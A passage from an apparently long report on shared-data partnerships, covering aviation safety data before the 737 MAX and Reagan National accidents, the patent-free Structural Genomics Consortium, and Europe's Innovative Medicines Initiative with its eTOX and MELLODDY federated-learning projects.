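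But Boeing had designed the software to act only in unusual conditions, so recordings of thousands of normal flights would have shown nothing wrong. The danger appeared when a sensor failed. Suppose, for illustration, that this happened once in 100,000 flights and that American airlines had made 50,000 flights with the MAX. The chance that none of their crews had encountered it would be 61%. If a crew had encountered it and recovered, the event would probably have looked like an isolated equipment fault. The crew could hardly have identified the cause, because Boeing had not described the software in the pilots' manuals.

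The clearest warning came the day before the first crash, when a different crew had the same malfunction on the same Lion Air aircraft and landed safely. ASIAS was built around American operators, so it would not normally have received data from this flight. Even if Lion Air had been a member, a programme designed to find trends would probably not have responded by the next day.

Pooled airline data therefore probably could not have revealed the fault before the first crash. Boeing's design documents were a better place to look, because the software was designed to rely on one sensor at a time. But ASIAS mainly collects records of how aircraft fly, and manufacturers have much more reason to keep their designs from competitors than airlines have to hide an unstable approach. ASIAS did study the MAX in 2019, looking for cases where the tail surface that controls the plane's pitch had moved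 on its own, but by then the analysts knew what to look for, as they had with wrong runways after Lexington.

### The collision near Reagan National Airport

When an American Airlines regional jet and an Army helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025, plenty of evidence of the danger was already on record. The jet was about to land on runway 33, and the helicopter was on a charted route along the Potomac River. A helicopter over the east bank at the route's recommended maximum height of 200 feet would pass only about 75 feet below a plane approaching that runway, and the gap narrowed farther from the bank.

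Homendy (2026) presented the findings to Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*. She chairs the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents. The table combines her figures with those from a Michigan Public report (2025).

| What the records show | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots' reports of close calls between planes and helicopters | February 2020 to October 2024 | 85 |
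| Planes and helicopters within 1 nautical mile of each other and 400 feet in height | October 2021 to December 2024 | 15,214 |
| The closest of these, within 1,500 feet of each other and 200 feet in height | October 2021 to December 2024 | 85 |
| Planes within 500 feet of helicopters on two routes past the airport | January 2018 to February 2025 | 348 |
| Collision alarms telling pilots to climb or descend, within 10 nautical miles | April 2023 to March 2025 | About 15 a month |

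The two figures of 85 match by coincidence. One is the number of events pilots chose to report, and the other comes from tracking data. The 85 closest encounters averaged more than two a month, or about one for every 11,000 commercial take-offs and landings.

The organisations involved had different parts of this evidence. ASIAS could have used the tracking data and the collision alarms, but nobody there was actively monitoring them. PSA Airlines, which operated the jet, took part in ASIAS and reviewed its pilots' reports and alarms, often several months late. It had no access to the tracking data that showed how common close encounters were.

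The Army did not take part in ASIAS or monitor recordings from its helicopters, so it did not know how often they flew above the route's maximum height. Pilots in the helicopter brigade had filed no operational hazard reports in the year before the accident. Most other helicopter operators did not know that their aircraft had been setting off alarms in airliners. One changed its procedures when it found out.

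The FAA's air traffic organisation had access to nearly all the data. One of its systems automatically produced 874 preliminary reports of possible risks around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. The staff who reviewed them classified none as a near-collision, because they looked mainly at whether anyone had broken a rule rather than at how dangerous the situation was.

Some of the airport's controllers did recognise the danger. After a military helicopter nearly hit a regional jet in the same area in 2013, a group of them proposed moving or removing the part of the route beside the airport. In later years they again proposed moving it, and members of the group recalled getting no explanation of why senior managers didn't move it. They also asked the FAA to mark the danger spots on the helicopter chart. The FAA refused, arguing in part that the term "hotspots" referred to movements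 on the ground.

Controllers filed 520 confidential reports about the airport between 2011 and August 2023, so a lack of reports can't explain this failure. They told investigators they felt comfortable filing them, although some other air traffic staff feared retaliation for raising safety problems. An audit covered by Claims Journal (2012) had already found that the FAA collected controllers' reports but did not use them effectively to improve safety. An official of the controllers' union disagreed and said the programme had successfully identified problems.

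### Who has to act

ASIAS can find a danger but can't order anyone to remove it. Its board sends findings about airline flights to the Team, which decides whether industry or government should act. The FAA can pressure an airline that ignores a known risk, but near Reagan National the FAA itself was responsible for the helicopter route. The NTSB, which is independent of the FAA, can only make recommendations.

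The FAA's own rules required it to review helicopter route charts every year, but investigators found no evidence that anyone had done so for the Washington chart. The NTSB named the placement of the route as part of the probable cause, along with the FAA's failure to review its routes and data regularly and to act on recommendations. The FAA removed that part of the route from its charts about six weeks after the crash.

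At Denver, the FAA and the industry had a team working specifically on the collision alarms, and they tried again when the first remedy fell short. Near Washington, several organisations had evidence of the danger, but none took responsibility for reducing the number of close encounters.

The NTSB wants the FAA to define objectively when two aircraft have come too close, and to publish a database of such encounters. A fixed definition would make it harder for a reviewer to dismiss a close call on the grounds that nobody had broken a rule. Publication would let airlines, helicopter operators and the press see clusters of close calls and ask why nobody had dealt with them. The FAA could build the database from tracking data, without using pilots' confidential reports. Homendy also called for the FAA to promptly notify everyone involved in a near-collision, and for the Transportation Department's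 inspector general to audit how the FAA's control towers share safety data with the operators around them.

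## The Structural Genomics Consortium from 2003: drug companies fund research that nobody may patent

Drug companies in the Structural Genomics Consortium help pay for laboratory research and accept that nobody may patent the results. The consortium gives the results to anyone who wants them, including competitors that paid nothing. Airlines, by contrast, pool their flight data on condition that very few people see them.

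GlaxoSmithKline, the Wellcome Trust and several Canadian funders set up the consortium in 2003 with $95 million, according to Donner, in *A conversation with Aled Edwards*, a 2014 interview with its chief executive. (Some accounts date it to 2004 because it did not become a legal entity until that July, as Ontario Genomics' *Structural Genomics Consortium* explains.)

### Protein structures and chemical probes

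Most medicines work by attaching to a protein, a long chain folded into a shape with pockets and grooves. A drug has to fit into one of these. If chemists know the position of the protein's atoms, they can see where a molecule might fit and how to make it fit more tightly. Otherwise they depend much more on trial and error.

To find a protein's shape, researchers usually make a pure sample of it, crystallise it and fire X-rays at the crystals. They work out where the atoms are from the pattern of scattered X-rays. Many proteins are hard to crystallise, so a laboratory can spend months on one without success. The consortium's scientists found that a protein often crystallises more easily with a small molecule attached, which gave them a reason to start doing chemistry as well.

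A protein's structure can show how to block it, but not whether blocking it would help a patient. To find that out, researchers use a chemical probe, a small molecule that acts strongly on one protein in living cells and has little effect on others. They could also edit the protein's gene, but Müller, Ackloo and colleagues point out in *Donated chemical probes for open science* that this usually removes the whole protein, takes time to have an effect and can't be reversed. A probe better imitates a drug, which often blocks just one part of a protein for a while.

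A poor probe can be worse than none, because if it also blocks a second protein, researchers may attribute the second protein's effects to the first. The consortium therefore tests its probes against many other proteins and looks for a control, a very similar molecule that does not act on the intended protein. If the control changes the cells in the same way as the probe does, the intended protein is probably not the cause. Making one probe to this standard takes one to two years and about €2 million.

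### The precedent in genetics

Drug companies got the idea for the Structural Genomics Consortium from the SNP Consortium's patent-free map of human genetic variants. According to the SGC's *How did the SGC get formed?*, Rob Cooke of Glaxo Wellcome asked his counterparts at other companies in 1999 whether they could do something similar for protein structures.

The SNP Consortium had set out to find 300,000 variants in two years. It released its findings quarterly, then monthly. It had published 1.4 million variants by the end of 2001 and eventually reached 1.8 million, according to *Openness as infrastructure*. Its funders contributed a little over $50 million, or about $28 per variant.

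Cooke and his colleagues wanted to pool the money that companies were already spending separately on the same proteins. The Wellcome Trust had its own reason. It was helping to build a synchrotron, a machine that produces very intense X-rays, and wanted researchers to use it.

The SNP Consortium was mapping variants across the whole genome, so its members did not have to agree on which genes mattered most. Protein structures are so much more expensive to determine that somebody has to decide which proteins to study first.

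### Why pay for something free?

The Structural Genomics Consortium's *Open Science Policy*, last reviewed in June 2020, bars its scientists from seeking patents on the results of any research they do while they hold an appointment there, even if someone else funds it. A scientist needs the board's approval to take on a project that conflicts with this rule. If the board refuses, the scientist must give up the project or leave.

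The rule does not restrict what others later do with the results, so any company, member or not, can use a published structure or probe to develop and patent its own drug.

The Structural Genomics Consortium currently asks members for €5 million over five years. In return they can nominate proteins for it to study, propose people for its board and committees, and send their own scientists to work in its laboratories, according to UIDP's *Open Science in Cross-Sector Partnerships*. In the early years the consortium worked on the proteins its funders nominated. The consortium's *Setting up partnerships to discover drug targets*, a 2010 presentation, gives its main goal as 1,000 structures of human proteins "selected by funders".

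The right to nominate proteins gives a company a reason to pay for membership. Suppose a company wants probes for three proteins that nobody else plans to study, and making the probes itself would cost about €6 million. If it joins for €5 million and the consortium makes all three, it saves about €1 million, even though its rivals get the probes too. But if another member was going to nominate the same three proteins, the company would do better to stay out and get the probes for free. The right to nominate therefore discourages free-riding only to the extent that companies want different proteins.

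The list also has to stay confidential until the results are out, because a company's nominations would show its rivals which diseases it planned to work on. Otherwise, companies would probably leave off the proteins they cared about most. Confidentiality also gives members a small head start, since a company that knows a structure is coming can have its chemists ready. But the confidentiality is only partial, because the 2020 policy requires the consortium to announce each project's general aims and expected results at the start, though not who asked for it.

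Aled Edwards, the chief executive, told companies that a dollar spent on the consortium and its network buys $10 or more of research, compared with $1 if they spend it internally. This is plausible if the consortium's 13 members in 2014 paid roughly equal amounts. As with SEMATECH, though, a member gets that much value only if it wants most of the research the others asked for.

Companies that fund the consortium may also learn things that are never published. GlaxoSmithKline, Pfizer and Novartis each contributed the equivalent of eight full-time staff to the first big probe project. The Structural Genomics Consortium's *Impact* claims that the organisations that helped make probes have been the most successful at turning them into drug candidates, because of the know-how and contacts they gained.

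### Numerical goals

The founders asked for the structures of 350 human proteins from a list they provided, by mid-2007. The consortium solved 465. In 2007 it promised 650 more, including some of the difficult proteins that sit in cell membranes. By 2011 it had solved 692.

Counting solved structures is a simple way to check whether the money has produced anything, but it also gives scientists a reason to choose proteins whose structures are easy to solve. The funders' list of proteins limited that choice, though some proteins on it were presumably easier than others.

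Edwards hired scientists to work on the consortium's goals instead of bringing together professors with their own research plans. He said that people lost their jobs if the consortium missed its objectives. In a 2010 presentation, the consortium advised others not to run such a project by committee or consensus. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team worked by consensus, but it needed airlines and manufacturers to carry out its decisions in their own organisations. The consortium did most of the work itself, so its chief executive could make the decisions.

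Dividing the whole $95 million by the first 465 structures gives about $204,000 each, though that money also had to equip the laboratories. By 2010 the consortium put the cost at about $150,000 per structure. Estimates for ordinary laboratories before these large projects began ranged from $100,000 to $300,000, so the savings per structure may not have been very large, and members saved mainly by sharing the cost.

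### The 2014 evaluation

The consortium commissioned an evaluation from the research institute RAND Europe and Canada's Institute on Governance. The resulting report, *The Structural Genomics Consortium* (Morgan Jones, Castle-Clarke and colleagues, 2014), compared the consortium's open model with other ways of funding drug discovery. It used several methods, including interviews with funders and others involved.

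*Reflections on the Future of Pharmaceutical Public-Private Partnerships*, a review that draws on the evaluation, reports that by 2013 the consortium had produced 1,195 protein structures, 98 antibodies, and 17 chemical probes and other compound tools.

RAND Europe's *Evaluation of the Structural Genomics Consortium* reports that funders valued quick research that other laboratories could reproduce. Many also saw the consortium as a way to "de-risk" new areas of science by finding out whether they were promising before spending much of their own money on them. A clear majority of interviewees welcomed open access. The evaluation concluded that the model was viable and that investors liked it, partly because it was more efficient than the usual public or commercial research.

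These findings are mostly the opinions of people already connected with the consortium. Funders had chosen to pay for it, and many of the scientists around it were getting expensive materials for free. Companies that had considered joining but declined might have been less favourable. The interviews also can't show what the same money would have achieved elsewhere.

Edwards acknowledged that there were no good measures for comparing the consortium with other partnerships. He also said that a dozen top scientists would have published good papers with the same money, and that the real benefit was the tools the consortium made available to everyone.

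Drug companies have at least kept funding the consortium. Three were doing so in 2010, and nine were members by 2014. The Structural Genomics Consortium's *About SGC* still gives the number as nine.

The Structural Genomics Consortium (2026) now reports much higher output, with more than 4,000 structures and more than 200 chemical probes. It also says it has sent out more than 50,000 probe samples, that researchers have used its probes in more than 13,000 publications, and that discoveries made with them "directly inspired" more than 85 clinical trials. The clinical trial figure is the hardest to interpret, because a trial can have many inspirations.

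### JQ1, from free sample to clinical trials

*Open Access Target Validation Is a More Efficient Way to Accelerate Drug Discovery* (Lee, 2015) traces what happened after the release of JQ1, the consortium's best-known probe. Lee worked for the consortium and was arguing for its model, but most of the dates come from a public register of clinical trials.

In 2005 the consortium began studying proteins that help control which genes a cell uses. In 2009 GlaxoSmithKline suggested making probes for these proteins and giving the probes away. On the advice of the company's scientists, the consortium began work on one of the proteins, BRD4, which plays a part in a rare and incurable cancer called NUT midline carcinoma. Within 11 months, the consortium and a university scientist in Boston had helped to design and make JQ1, which blocks BRD4. In the laboratory, JQ1 caused patients' cancer cells to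 mature or die.

The team published the work in December 2010 and sent JQ1 to anyone who asked. GlaxoSmithKline and Pfizer released similar probes. Within six months, researchers had used these compounds to link this family of proteins to leukaemia, multiple myeloma, heart disease, septic shock and HIV infection.

Companies then began testing their own drugs against the same family of proteins. The table gives each company's first registered trial.

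| Registered | Company | Drug | Disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2012 | GlaxoSmithKline | GSK525762 | NUT midline carcinoma and other cancers |
| October 2012 | OncoEthix | OTX015 | Blood cancers |
| September 2013 | Constellation | CPI-0610 | Lymphoma |
| November 2013 | Tensha | TEN-010 | Solid tumours |
| February 2015 | Bayer | BAY 1238097 | Advanced cancers |
| March 2015 | AbbVie | ABBV-075 | Several cancers |

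By March 2015 the six companies had registered 12 trials, and three small companies, OncoEthix, Constellation and Tensha, accounted for nine of them. This is good evidence that outsiders could build on open research. It also counts against the consortium's claim that its partners benefit the most, although one family of proteins is too small a sample to settle this.

It is harder to tell how many of the trials depended on JQ1. GlaxoSmithKline had its own probe and knew enough about these proteins to advise the consortium, so it might have reached a trial just as soon without JQ1. All 12 trials were also at an early stage, when companies mainly test safety and dosage, so they show that companies were interested but not that the drugs worked.

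JQ1 was also probably an unusually successful probe. Lee complains that scientists have given far more attention to the consortium's earlier probes than to its later ones, so making a new tool freely available does not guarantee that people will use it.

### Who develops a discovery without an owner?

The usual argument for drug patents is that clinical trials are expensive, and a company won't pay for them if competitors can copy the drug afterwards. A discovery that nobody owns might therefore never become a medicine.

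The consortium replies that it makes research tools, and that companies can patent the medicines they develop with them. The six companies in the table each had their own drug to test, so the lack of a patent on JQ1 did not deter them. But this reply works less well if a probe itself turns out to be a good medicine, because no company can patent a compound once the consortium has published it, and the usual incentive to pay for trials is then much weaker.

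Open release also saves time. The consortium made a probe called UNC0638 available on 1 June 2010, before publishing a paper on it. By July, more than a dozen laboratories were using it or planning to, for work on problems including leukaemia, dormant HIV and cocaine addiction. Edwards said the consortium could also work with anybody without negotiating through universities' patent offices. He credited this to its public funders, whose involvement assured scientists that it was serving the public good. He was sure many would refuse to collaborate if drug companies paid for everything.

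Müller and colleagues cite earlier research by consortium members, which found that legal restrictions on obtaining a compound significantly reduced its later use in published studies. That fits the argument, but the compounds that companies restrict may differ in other ways from those they give away.

In 2010 the consortium proposed going much further by running Phase II trials, the first real test of whether most drugs work, without patents. Its example was drugs that block Aurora kinases, proteins that cells need to divide. More than 60 organisations had laboratory programmes with patents for these drugs. Eleven compounds were in Phase I trials and another four in Phase II, and the consortium estimated that the organisations had spent more than £200 million. It could find only rumours about the trials' results, so some companies could have been spending money to test an approach that another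 company already knew had failed.

This is a strong argument for publishing the results of trials, but a weaker one for giving up patents on the drugs. In a trial, the compound being tested is the product a company hopes to sell, so the distinction between tools and medicines no longer supports giving up patents. The consortium's main programme in 2026 still ends well before trials. The Innovative Medicines Initiative, a larger European partnership, avoided the problem by letting participants own what they discover.

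### Who chooses the proteins?

Some academics objected that the consortium was "doing industry's business with the public purse", as Edwards put it. Taxpayers and charities paid part of the bill, while drug companies helped choose the proteins.

He replied that the consortium spent most of its time on proteins that ordinary research grants neglect. Scientists have continued to study the same few proteins even though sequencing the human genome revealed thousands of others, partly because good tools exist only for the familiar ones. Drug companies looking for new ideas also have an interest in the unfamiliar ones. The consortium also worked on 100 proteins from parasites, which were probably not the companies' priority.

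In one scheme, the Structural Genomics Consortium invited scientists outside its membership to nominate proteins. It ranked the proteins by how strongly they were linked to a disease, whether there was a plausible idea for a treatment, how badly researchers needed tools and how likely they were to use them. Patients' groups have also funded projects. CHDI, a foundation for research on Huntington's disease, agreed with the consortium that neither would patent anything from their joint work.

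These arrangements only partly answer the objection. Because results are open, companies can't keep the benefits of public money to themselves, but they can still influence which diseases get attention. Keeping nominations secret makes companies willing to nominate their most important proteins, but it also makes the consortium harder to hold to account, because outsiders can't check how much influence each company has had.

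Edwards had trouble satisfying both sides. Governments asked him why they should contribute if industry found the work so valuable, and companies asked why they should pay for basic science.

### Donated probes and Target 2035

Drug companies already had many good probes left over from drug projects. In 2017 the consortium started a programme to release some of them. Seven companies, among them Bayer, Pfizer and Takeda, agreed to donate ten each. Scientists from the companies reviewed one another's proposals, and then a panel of independent experts reviewed them. Müller and colleagues estimated that making the 70 compounds from scratch would cost at least €140 million. Donating them cost the companies much less, although many still needed controls and further testing. The consortium now counts more than 140 donated probes, some from universities.

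Even so, researchers have probes for only a small fraction of the roughly 20,000 human proteins. The consortium leads Target 2035, which aims to find molecules that alter the activity of most human proteins by 2035. At €2 million each, probes for 10,000 proteins would cost €20 billion. The consortium has made about 20 probes a year over the past decade, and making 10,000 at that rate would take 500 years.

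The consortium hopes machine learning will make the first step, finding any molecule that binds to the protein, much cheaper. A model needs to learn from many examples of molecules that do and don't bind, and the consortium says no existing dataset is large or reliable enough, so it plans to produce the data itself for thousands of proteins. One of its methods uses huge collections of molecules, each with a piece of DNA attached as a barcode. Researchers mix the molecules with a protein, wash away those that don't stick and read the barcodes on the rest.

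The consortium publishes the data on a platform called AIRCHECK, where researchers can also train and compare models. In open contests, teams use their models to predict which molecules will bind, and laboratories test the predictions. Scientists can also send in a purified protein for screening if they let the consortium share the data, and in return they receive the molecules confirmed to bind. This arrangement is much like the nomination list, except that the scientist contributes a protein instead of money.

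Technology companies can join for €2 million over five years, which gives them access to the consortium's proteins and expertise and the chance to work with its scientists. Companies may be less willing to pay for training data than for probes. A probe is useful mainly to people interested in one protein, so a company has good reason to pay for a say in which proteins come first. A large set of binding data could improve predictions for many proteins, including ones that nobody nominated, so a company would lose less by staying out.

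## The Innovative Medicines Initiative from 2008: public money matched by company staff and data

The Innovative Medicines Initiative was a partnership between the European Union and EFPIA, the trade association for Europe's research-based drug companies. It began in 2008, partly because drug companies were moving their research out of Europe. The two sides planned to spend about €5.3 billion by 2024, which made it much larger than SEMATECH or the Structural Genomics Consortium. The companies wanted fewer drugs to fail late in development, after years of spending, and hoped to achieve this by working together on the tools and data they all use.

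### Public cash and company staff

The EU's half of the money paid for the work of universities, research institutes, small firms, patients' groups and regulators. Large drug companies got none of it. They had to match it, mostly in kind. According to Laverty and Meulien (2019), in *The Innovative Medicines Initiative*, this usually meant the time of company researchers, along with materials and equipment. (Both worked for the Initiative, Meulien as its executive director.)

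The table shows what each side had committed to projects by June 2023. The figures come from the European Commission's *Interim evaluation of the Innovative Health Initiative (IHI)* (2024). The consultancy Prognos prepared the report, which also serves as the final evaluation of the second programme.

| | First programme, from 2008 | Second programme, from 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | €936 million | €1,452 million |
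| Drug companies | €914 million | €1,300 million |
| Charities and other industries | – | €203 million |
| Total | €1,850 million | €2,955 million |

The total of €4.8 billion is somewhat less than the two sides had planned. In the second programme, 89% of the drug companies' contribution was in kind. Universities received 53% of the EU's money, non-profit research institutes 23% and small firms 12%.

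In-kind contributions bring company scientists into the project, much as SEMATECH's members sent engineers to Austin. But these contributions make it hard to tell how much extra research the public money has bought. If a company assigns ten scientists to a joint project to do work they would have done anyway, it meets its obligation without adding any research. *More private than public*, by the lobbying watchdog Corporate Europe Observatory, quotes EFPIA admitting that some projects "replicate work that individual companies would have had to do anyway".

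EFPIA meant this as a selling point, because each company would save money. Irwin and Klenow's sharing hypothesis also predicts such savings, and they saw no case for a subsidy if that hypothesis held. Flamm and Wang's objection applies here too, since sharing the cost of early work can make later projects worth starting.

The rules of the second programme required the EU and its partners to contribute equally, so the ratio of their contributions would have been close to one even if the companies had done no extra research. The European Commission's *Interim Evaluation of the Horizon Europe Framework Programme for Research and Innovation* (2025) acknowledges this rule, but treats the ratio, €1.06 from partners for every euro of EU money, as strong evidence that public funding attracts private research.

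### How a project began

Most projects started when a group of companies agreed on a shared problem and decided what each would commit to solving it. The Initiative matched the value of those commitments with EU money, and the two together made up the project's budget. The companies drafted a description of the topic. The Commission, a scientific committee and representatives of national governments commented on it, and then the governing board voted. The Commission and EFPIA each held five of the board's ten seats.

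An open competition followed. Universities, small firms and others formed teams and sent in short proposals, which independent experts ranked. Only the top team went on to the second stage, where it merged with the group of companies. Together they wrote a full proposal for the experts to review. If it passed, the partners signed an agreement on ownership and access to data, and the project then received its funding. Outside experts therefore chose which academics would work on the question the companies had chosen.

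The second programme used this procedure for 16 of its 23 calls for proposals. In the other seven, companies and public partners applied together from the start. The Initiative used this quicker route for Ebola in 2014 and for the coronavirus in 2020, when it received 121 proposals. Over the whole programme, 579 eligible proposals led to 123 projects.

The projects averaged 25 participants, about six of them EFPIA companies, and the largest had 87. Laverty and Meulien acknowledge that researchers who already knew many potential partners had an advantage in forming teams this large, and that the Initiative's staff could not help the others because they had to treat all applicants alike. They also say that large projects sometimes struggled to change course when the science advanced.

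### Who owns the results

Before a project starts, each partner lists what it is bringing, such as compounds, software or data, and keeps its rights to this "background". New results belong to the partner that produced them. All partners get basic rights to use the results on equal terms, and anyone who wants to exploit a result commercially negotiates with its owner.

The Structural Genomics Consortium bans patents, which limits it to research tools. The Innovative Medicines Initiative could also support work on new antibiotics and vaccines, because a company could own what it developed. Letting companies own their results also gave partners less reason to hold back good ideas, which Branstetter and Sakakibara suspected companies had done in Japan.

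In the European Lead Factory, one example of this arrangement, seven drug companies contributed molecules from their private collections, and public partners added more, for a total of over 500,000. An outside scientist with an idea for treating a disease could ask the project to test the whole collection against a particular protein. Margit Mahlapuu of the University of Gothenburg did this for a protein involved in type 2 diabetes and founded a company to develop the molecules found in the search. Her company later made an agreement with the drug company Servier. The contributing companies gave outside scientists access to a collection that no university could have afforded to build, and in return they could search one another's molecules.

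Public institutions initially worried that companies would block publications or take all the patents. Laverty and Meulien say this did not happen, and cite nearly 5,000 papers by the end of 2018. That count omits whatever partners decided not to publish, but it shows that academics were generally able to publish. In 2017 an expert panel still recommended more flexible ownership rules that would let partners negotiate exclusive rights.

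### eTOX: sharing old animal studies

Before a company gives a new compound to people, it gives it to animals, often daily for weeks or months, and checks their organs for damage. If the company then drops the compound, the study usually stays in its archive. Its rivals might therefore spend money testing compounds that it already knows are harmful.

Thirteen drug companies began pooling these studies in 2010, in a project called eTOX. By 2014 they had contributed more than 4,000 studies of over 1,400 compounds, according to Cases and colleagues in *The eTOX Data-Sharing Project to Advance in Silico Drug-Induced Toxicity Prediction*. Many of the reports existed only on paper or as scans, so the partners had to extract the findings and enter them in a database. They also had to agree on a common vocabulary, since one laboratory might write "enlarged liver" and another "hepatomegaly".

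The most sensitive information was the chemical structure of each compound, because rivals could use it to work out what a company was working on. Lhasa Limited, a British non-profit that makes software for predicting toxicity, held the data as a neutral operator, much as MITRE does for American airlines. Companies decided how confidential each record was, and could share animal test results without showing the structure to other companies. Hiding the structure also prevented researchers from learning which chemical features caused the harm.

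The simplest way to use the database is to look up compounds similar to a new one and see what they did to animals. The partners also used it to build models that predict harm from a compound's structure. López-Massaguer and colleagues describe the method in *Generating Modeling Data From Repeat-Dose Toxicity Reports* (2018). They standardised the terms, selected studies done under similar conditions, and then grouped related findings into broader types of damage. Without the selection, a compound might look safe only because its owner had tested it briefly or at a low dose.

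They tested the method by building proof-of-concept models for three kinds of liver damage: degeneration, inflammation and abnormal but non-cancerous growth. A chemist could use the models' predictions to decide which of several candidates to test first, but they would not replace the test.

The project overcame the companies' reluctance to share, and several of them kept using the database to assess new compounds. It probably helped that many of the compounds were old or abandoned. A company loses little by telling its rivals about a drug it no longer plans to sell, and learning from their failures may save it years of work.

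### MELLODDY: training a model without pooling the data

Companies have much more to lose by sharing results on molecules they are still developing. In the MELLODDY project (2019–2022), ten drug companies trained a model on such results without handing them over. The data came from laboratory tests of how molecules act on proteins, how the body would absorb and break down the molecules, and whether they might cause harm.

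The method is called federated learning. A model of this kind contains a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Training means changing the weights little by little until the model's predictions match known results. In federated learning, the companies share these changes and keep the data:

1. Every company starts with an identical copy of the shared part of the model.
2. Each company runs its copy on some of its own molecules, compares the predictions with its own test results, and calculates how to change the weights to reduce the errors.
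3. It disguises these changes and sends them to a central server.
4. The server adds up the changes from all the companies and sends back the total.
5. Every company applies the total to its copy, so that all the copies are identical again, and the process repeats.

The disguise matters because a company's changes can themselves give away something about its molecules. The trick is to add random numbers that cancel out in the total. Suppose that three companies want to change one weight by 5, 2 and −1. The first two agree on a secret number, 10, which the first adds and the second subtracts. The first and third do the same with 3, and the second and third with 4. The server then receives

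- 5 + 10 + 3 = 18
- 2 − 10 + 4 = −4
- −1 − 3 − 4 = −8

These add up to 6, the same as 5 + 2 − 1, but the server can't work out any company's real figure from what it received.

The companies shared only the layers of the model that turn a description of a molecule into general chemical features. Each company kept its own final layer, which used these features to predict the results of its own tests. No company had to tell the others which tests it ran, which would have revealed the diseases it was interested in. The Structural Genomics Consortium keeps its members' lists of proteins confidential for the same reason.

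*MELLODDY* (Heyndrickx et al., 2023) reports the results of training a joint model on data from ten companies, covering more than 21 million molecules and 2.6 billion test results. Each company found that the joint model made better predictions overall than a model trained only on the company's own data. The partners announced in 2022 that the joint model was up to 4% better at sorting molecules into active and inactive, and typically at least 2% better at estimating how active they were. It could also make confident predictions for about 10% more of the new kinds of molecules.

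These gains are small for so much data. The companies already owned some of the world's largest collections of this kind of data, so each had less to learn from the others than a small firm would have. More data continued to help, but by less and less. The gains were much larger for tests of safety and of what the body does to a drug. Companies run similar tests of this kind whatever disease they are working on, which probably made one company's results more useful to another. This fits the finding from Japan that consortia do better when their members' technologies are similar.

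Federated learning still leaves companies tempted to free-ride, because nobody can see anyone else's data or easily check whether a company has left out its best results. That company still receives the shared layers, although they will be less well suited to its own molecules. Federated learning also doesn't guarantee secrecy, because someone with access to a finished model can sometimes work out whether a particular molecule was in the training data. The partners had the system audited for this kind of leak before they relied on it.

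### What the evaluations found

For most of its first decade, the Initiative had no agreed way to measure its effect on society. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, two evaluations of the first programme had recommended performance indicators, but the Initiative still had none when an expert panel reviewed it in 2017.

The panel considered the Initiative's most important achievement to be that competing drug companies had found a way to work together, and said the Initiative had built trust between them, small firms and universities. But the panel found only "limited examples" of faster drug development or of safer and more effective treatments reaching patients, Science|Business reported at the time. It also found too little data to show that the Initiative would keep the European industry at the forefront of innovation.

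Meulien called the report balanced. He admitted that it was very hard to measure any effect on health systems or competitiveness and to attribute it to the Initiative, and said the Initiative's real impact might not be clear until after it had finished. His point about timing was reasonable, since a new medicine can take 10 to 15 years to develop and the second programme's first projects were only two years old.

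The board adopted ten indicators after the 2017 review. The table shows most of the results in the European Commission's 2024 evaluation.

| Indicator for the second programme | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Project outputs that reached a significant milestone | 50 | 439 |
| New tools and processes in use at partner companies | 50 | 524 |
| New ways of classifying diseases or patients | 30 | 46 |
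| Publications | 1,500 | 2,167 |
| Projects that gave outsiders access to outputs | 50% | 58% |
| Contributions from outside the drug industry | €300 million | €270 million |
| Projects that involved patients' or health workers' groups | 80% | 63% |
| Small firms' share of project places | 20% | 16% |

If a programme beats a target almost nine times over, the target was probably too low or the definition too broad. Laverty and Meulien list publications among the milestones, and training materials and services among the outputs that could count, so a training course could count as much as a new drug candidate.

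The Initiative's papers were cited about twice as often as the world average. But half the universities in the second programme were among the 1% of organisations most involved in the EU's overall research programme, and scientists at such places tend to write well-cited papers whoever funds them.

The evaluators were supposed to compare the programme's benefits with its costs, but concluded that they couldn't because many benefits had yet to appear, the goals were too varied to add up, and no similar programme existed for comparison. They instead examined how well the Initiative was run, and found its administrative costs reasonable, at 4.5% of the EU's contribution. They also interviewed 20 people, all of whom worked for the Initiative, represented its partners or member countries, or took part in its projects. The evaluation of the Structural Genomics Consortium had a similar weakness.

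The European Commission's 2025 evaluation is more positive. By then the EU had approved an Ebola vaccine in 2020 and Emblaveo, a drug combination for infections that resist other antibiotics, in April 2024. The Initiative had supported trials of both. Two of the Emblaveo studies had begun in 2015, so the 2017 panel could not have counted the drug as a success.

These are better evidence than a count of outputs, but they don't show whether the medicines would have arrived later, or not at all, without the Initiative. The Commission says the Initiative was usually one of several funders. The Commission is also judging a partnership in which it held half the board seats.

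### Who set the agenda?

Corporate Europe Observatory argued in 2020 that drug companies had used the Initiative to spend public money on their own priorities. It compared the projects with 25 areas that the World Health Organization had identified in 2013 as most in need of new medicines, both in Europe and worldwide. It found 17 projects on Alzheimer's disease, 12 on diabetes and 10 on cancer, all areas where the industry was already investing heavily. Seven of the 25 areas, including hearing loss and conditions affecting newborn babies, had no projects. Another four, including malaria and HIV, had at most one loosely related project.

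The drug bulletin Prescrire's *The Innovative Medicines Initiative* (2022) repeated the charge, drawing on a report by two campaign groups. It also relayed the groups' complaint that companies had used projects to lobby regulators and patients.

Corporate Europe Observatory's project count can miss research that applies to many diseases, because the group mostly searched project descriptions for the names of diseases. It also didn't weight projects by cost. In the second programme, infections received the largest share of spending, 36%. Much of that went to work on Ebola, the coronavirus and antibiotic-resistant bacteria. Society needs new antibiotics, but companies struggle to make money from them.

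The Initiative's own indicator is not evidence against the charge either. It showed projects in 11 of 12 priority areas, but those 12 were the areas the partners had included in their research agenda, so it could not show what they had left out.

The Initiative's office told Corporate Europe Observatory that its job was to improve the health of Europeans, and that other EU programmes covered HIV and diseases of poverty. The campaign group replied that HIV was spreading in parts of Europe and that nothing in the Initiative's founding law limited it to European diseases. Laverty and Meulien defend the companies' role more directly, arguing that companies know best where drug development goes wrong and which problems they can solve together, and that they share each project's work and obligations.

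The sharpest dispute was about epidemics. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, minutes of a March 2018 board meeting show that the Commission proposed "biopreparedness" (preparing for epidemics) as a regulatory topic and that the industry side rejected it. Two years later, the Initiative launched an emergency €45 million call for proposals on coronavirus treatments and tests. It had also responded to Ebola after an outbreak had begun.

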